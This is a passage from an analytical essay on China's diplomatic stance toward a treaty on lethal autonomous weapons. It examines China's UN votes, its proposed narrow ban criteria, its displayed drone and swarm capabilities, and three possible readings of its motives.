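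China also differs from the US, Russia and Israel in that it has not adopted their position that existing humanitarian law is enough. In its paper for the 2016 Review Conference, China doubted that the law could deal with these weapons, and so raised the idea of a protocol. It has since stressed compliance with the law, for instance in a working paper submitted to the Convention's parties (China, 2025).

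### Abstentions in New York

As far as the published lists show, China has never voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations, it abstained in the First Committee in 2023, alongside Israel, Iran, Turkey and four others. It abstained again in the full Assembly in December 2024 and seems to have done the same in 2025. Løvold names the five states that voted against the resolution in October 2026. China is not one of them, but he does not say whether it supported the resolution or abstained.

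China's preferred forum may explain some of this. China has repeatedly called the Convention the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons, and its Foreign Ministry said so again in October 2024, when the committee was considering informal talks in New York. That view would have given China good reason to abstain that year, but less reason in 2025, when the resolution no longer provided for such talks. However, Stop Killer Robots points out that the 2025 resolution also noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. China may have disliked that paragraph if it wanted to settle the scope first.

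The 2026 vote matters more because that resolution called on the Convention to "advance to negotiations". If China voted for it, its position has changed, and the Guardian's report of its "support or willingness" would be easier to believe. If China abstained, it declined to endorse negotiations three weeks before a conference at which it reportedly favoured a protocol.

### What China is building

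*The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes the United States and China as "widely acknowledged to possess far more advanced capabilities" than the armies fighting in Ukraine. This may be true, but China publishes no budget for autonomous weapons and has fought no recent war that left wreckage for outsiders to examine. Most of what is known comes from parades, arms fairs and state television, where China has an incentive to impress.

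At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed stealthy combat drones, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Jiu Tian, a very large drone that can reportedly release about a hundred smaller ones in the air, first flew in December. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones. Nobody can approve 200 attacks one by one at the speed of a battle, so if the report is true, software would have to make many of the choices, though not necessarily the choice of human targets.

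China also exports weapons, and accounted for 5.9 percent of the world's major arms exports in 2020–24, more than Italy or Israel. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones they advertised as capable of lethal strikes with full autonomy. Esper was making a case against China, and the advertising does not prove that the drones could do this. Even if they worked as advertised, China's proposed ban would cover them only if they also attacked indiscriminately, ignored any order to stop and taught themselves new abilities.

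### Trump and Xi on human control

During the conference week, the American delegation told the other parties that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarized by Bot Mutiny. The summary includes no Chinese account of the talks and mentions no agreement or joint text. The discussion could have been anything from a prepared exchange to a sentence in a longer conversation.

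The phrase "human control" would be notable if the Americans chose it, because Chinese officials use it while Washington has long preferred "human judgment". But the wording may equally be the Guardian's. What the two presidents meant by control also matters, since each government could say that its present weapons already meet the standard.

Earlier summits are a reason for caution. Before President Biden met Xi in November 2023, press reports predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, but the two leaders agreed only to hold talks about AI. A year later they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That political statement covered a decision neither government wanted to give to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance. A similar statement on autonomous weapons would still be worth having, mostly because neither country could then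 easily argue that the subject was too vague for rules. However, the two countries could make such a statement outside the Convention.

### How to read China's position

China may sincerely want a narrow treaty against a real but distant danger. That would explain why it emphasizes runaway learning, which poorly describes today's drones. China belongs to all five of the Convention's protocols, and it has accepted a ban that affected a Chinese product. In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could damage soldiers' eyes, and three years later China accepted the protocol on blinding lasers. The Communist Party also insists on firm political control of the army, which gives it reason to dislike a weapon that nobody can stop.

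A less generous reading is that China gets credit for supporting a ban without giving anything up. Its five criteria and its decision to limit the ban to use both fit this reading well. The Geneva conference did not test China's sincerity, because Russia was certain to object and China never had to say which protocol it would sign. Chinese officials also use the issue to criticize the United States. Sun warned countries not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI, and in the same speech he accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" with its nuclear alliances.

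But a government interested only in good publicity would sign voluntary declarations, which would constrain it even less than a narrow treaty, and China has become reluctant to do so. It endorsed the statement from the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, but declined the next one in Seoul in 2024, which the United States endorsed. Neither country endorsed the declaration in A Coruña in February 2026, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. This fits a third reading, in which China is unwilling to commit itself before its main rival does. The post argues that Washington prefers to write rules in a "small circle" of allies and does not want to shape standards with China. If Beijing agrees, it has reason to distrust texts from such summits and to prefer the Convention, where it has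 a veto.

Caution seems to explain China's conduct best, though the less generous reading is still possible. A cautious government would keep its offer of a treaty open, attach conditions to it, abstain while others voted, and define the ban so narrowly that an early agreement could not hurt it, which is roughly what China has done. The Seoul summit fits this explanation less well, because China did not commit to the text there even though the United States had. But the text was voluntary and came from a process led by American allies.

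China supports a binding protocol in principle, so it does not belong on the list of governments that reject a treaty. On which weapons a treaty should forbid, however, it is much closer to the United States, Russia and Israel than to Austria or Brazil. The United States, Russia and Israel could also have supported a protocol in principle while insisting on criteria that none of their weapons would meet, and they would have avoided most of the blame for November's result. They may have feared that negotiations, once open, would produce a wider ban than China's five criteria would allow. China has the same veto and was apparently willing to take that risk, or else it counted on Russia to keep negotiations from opening.
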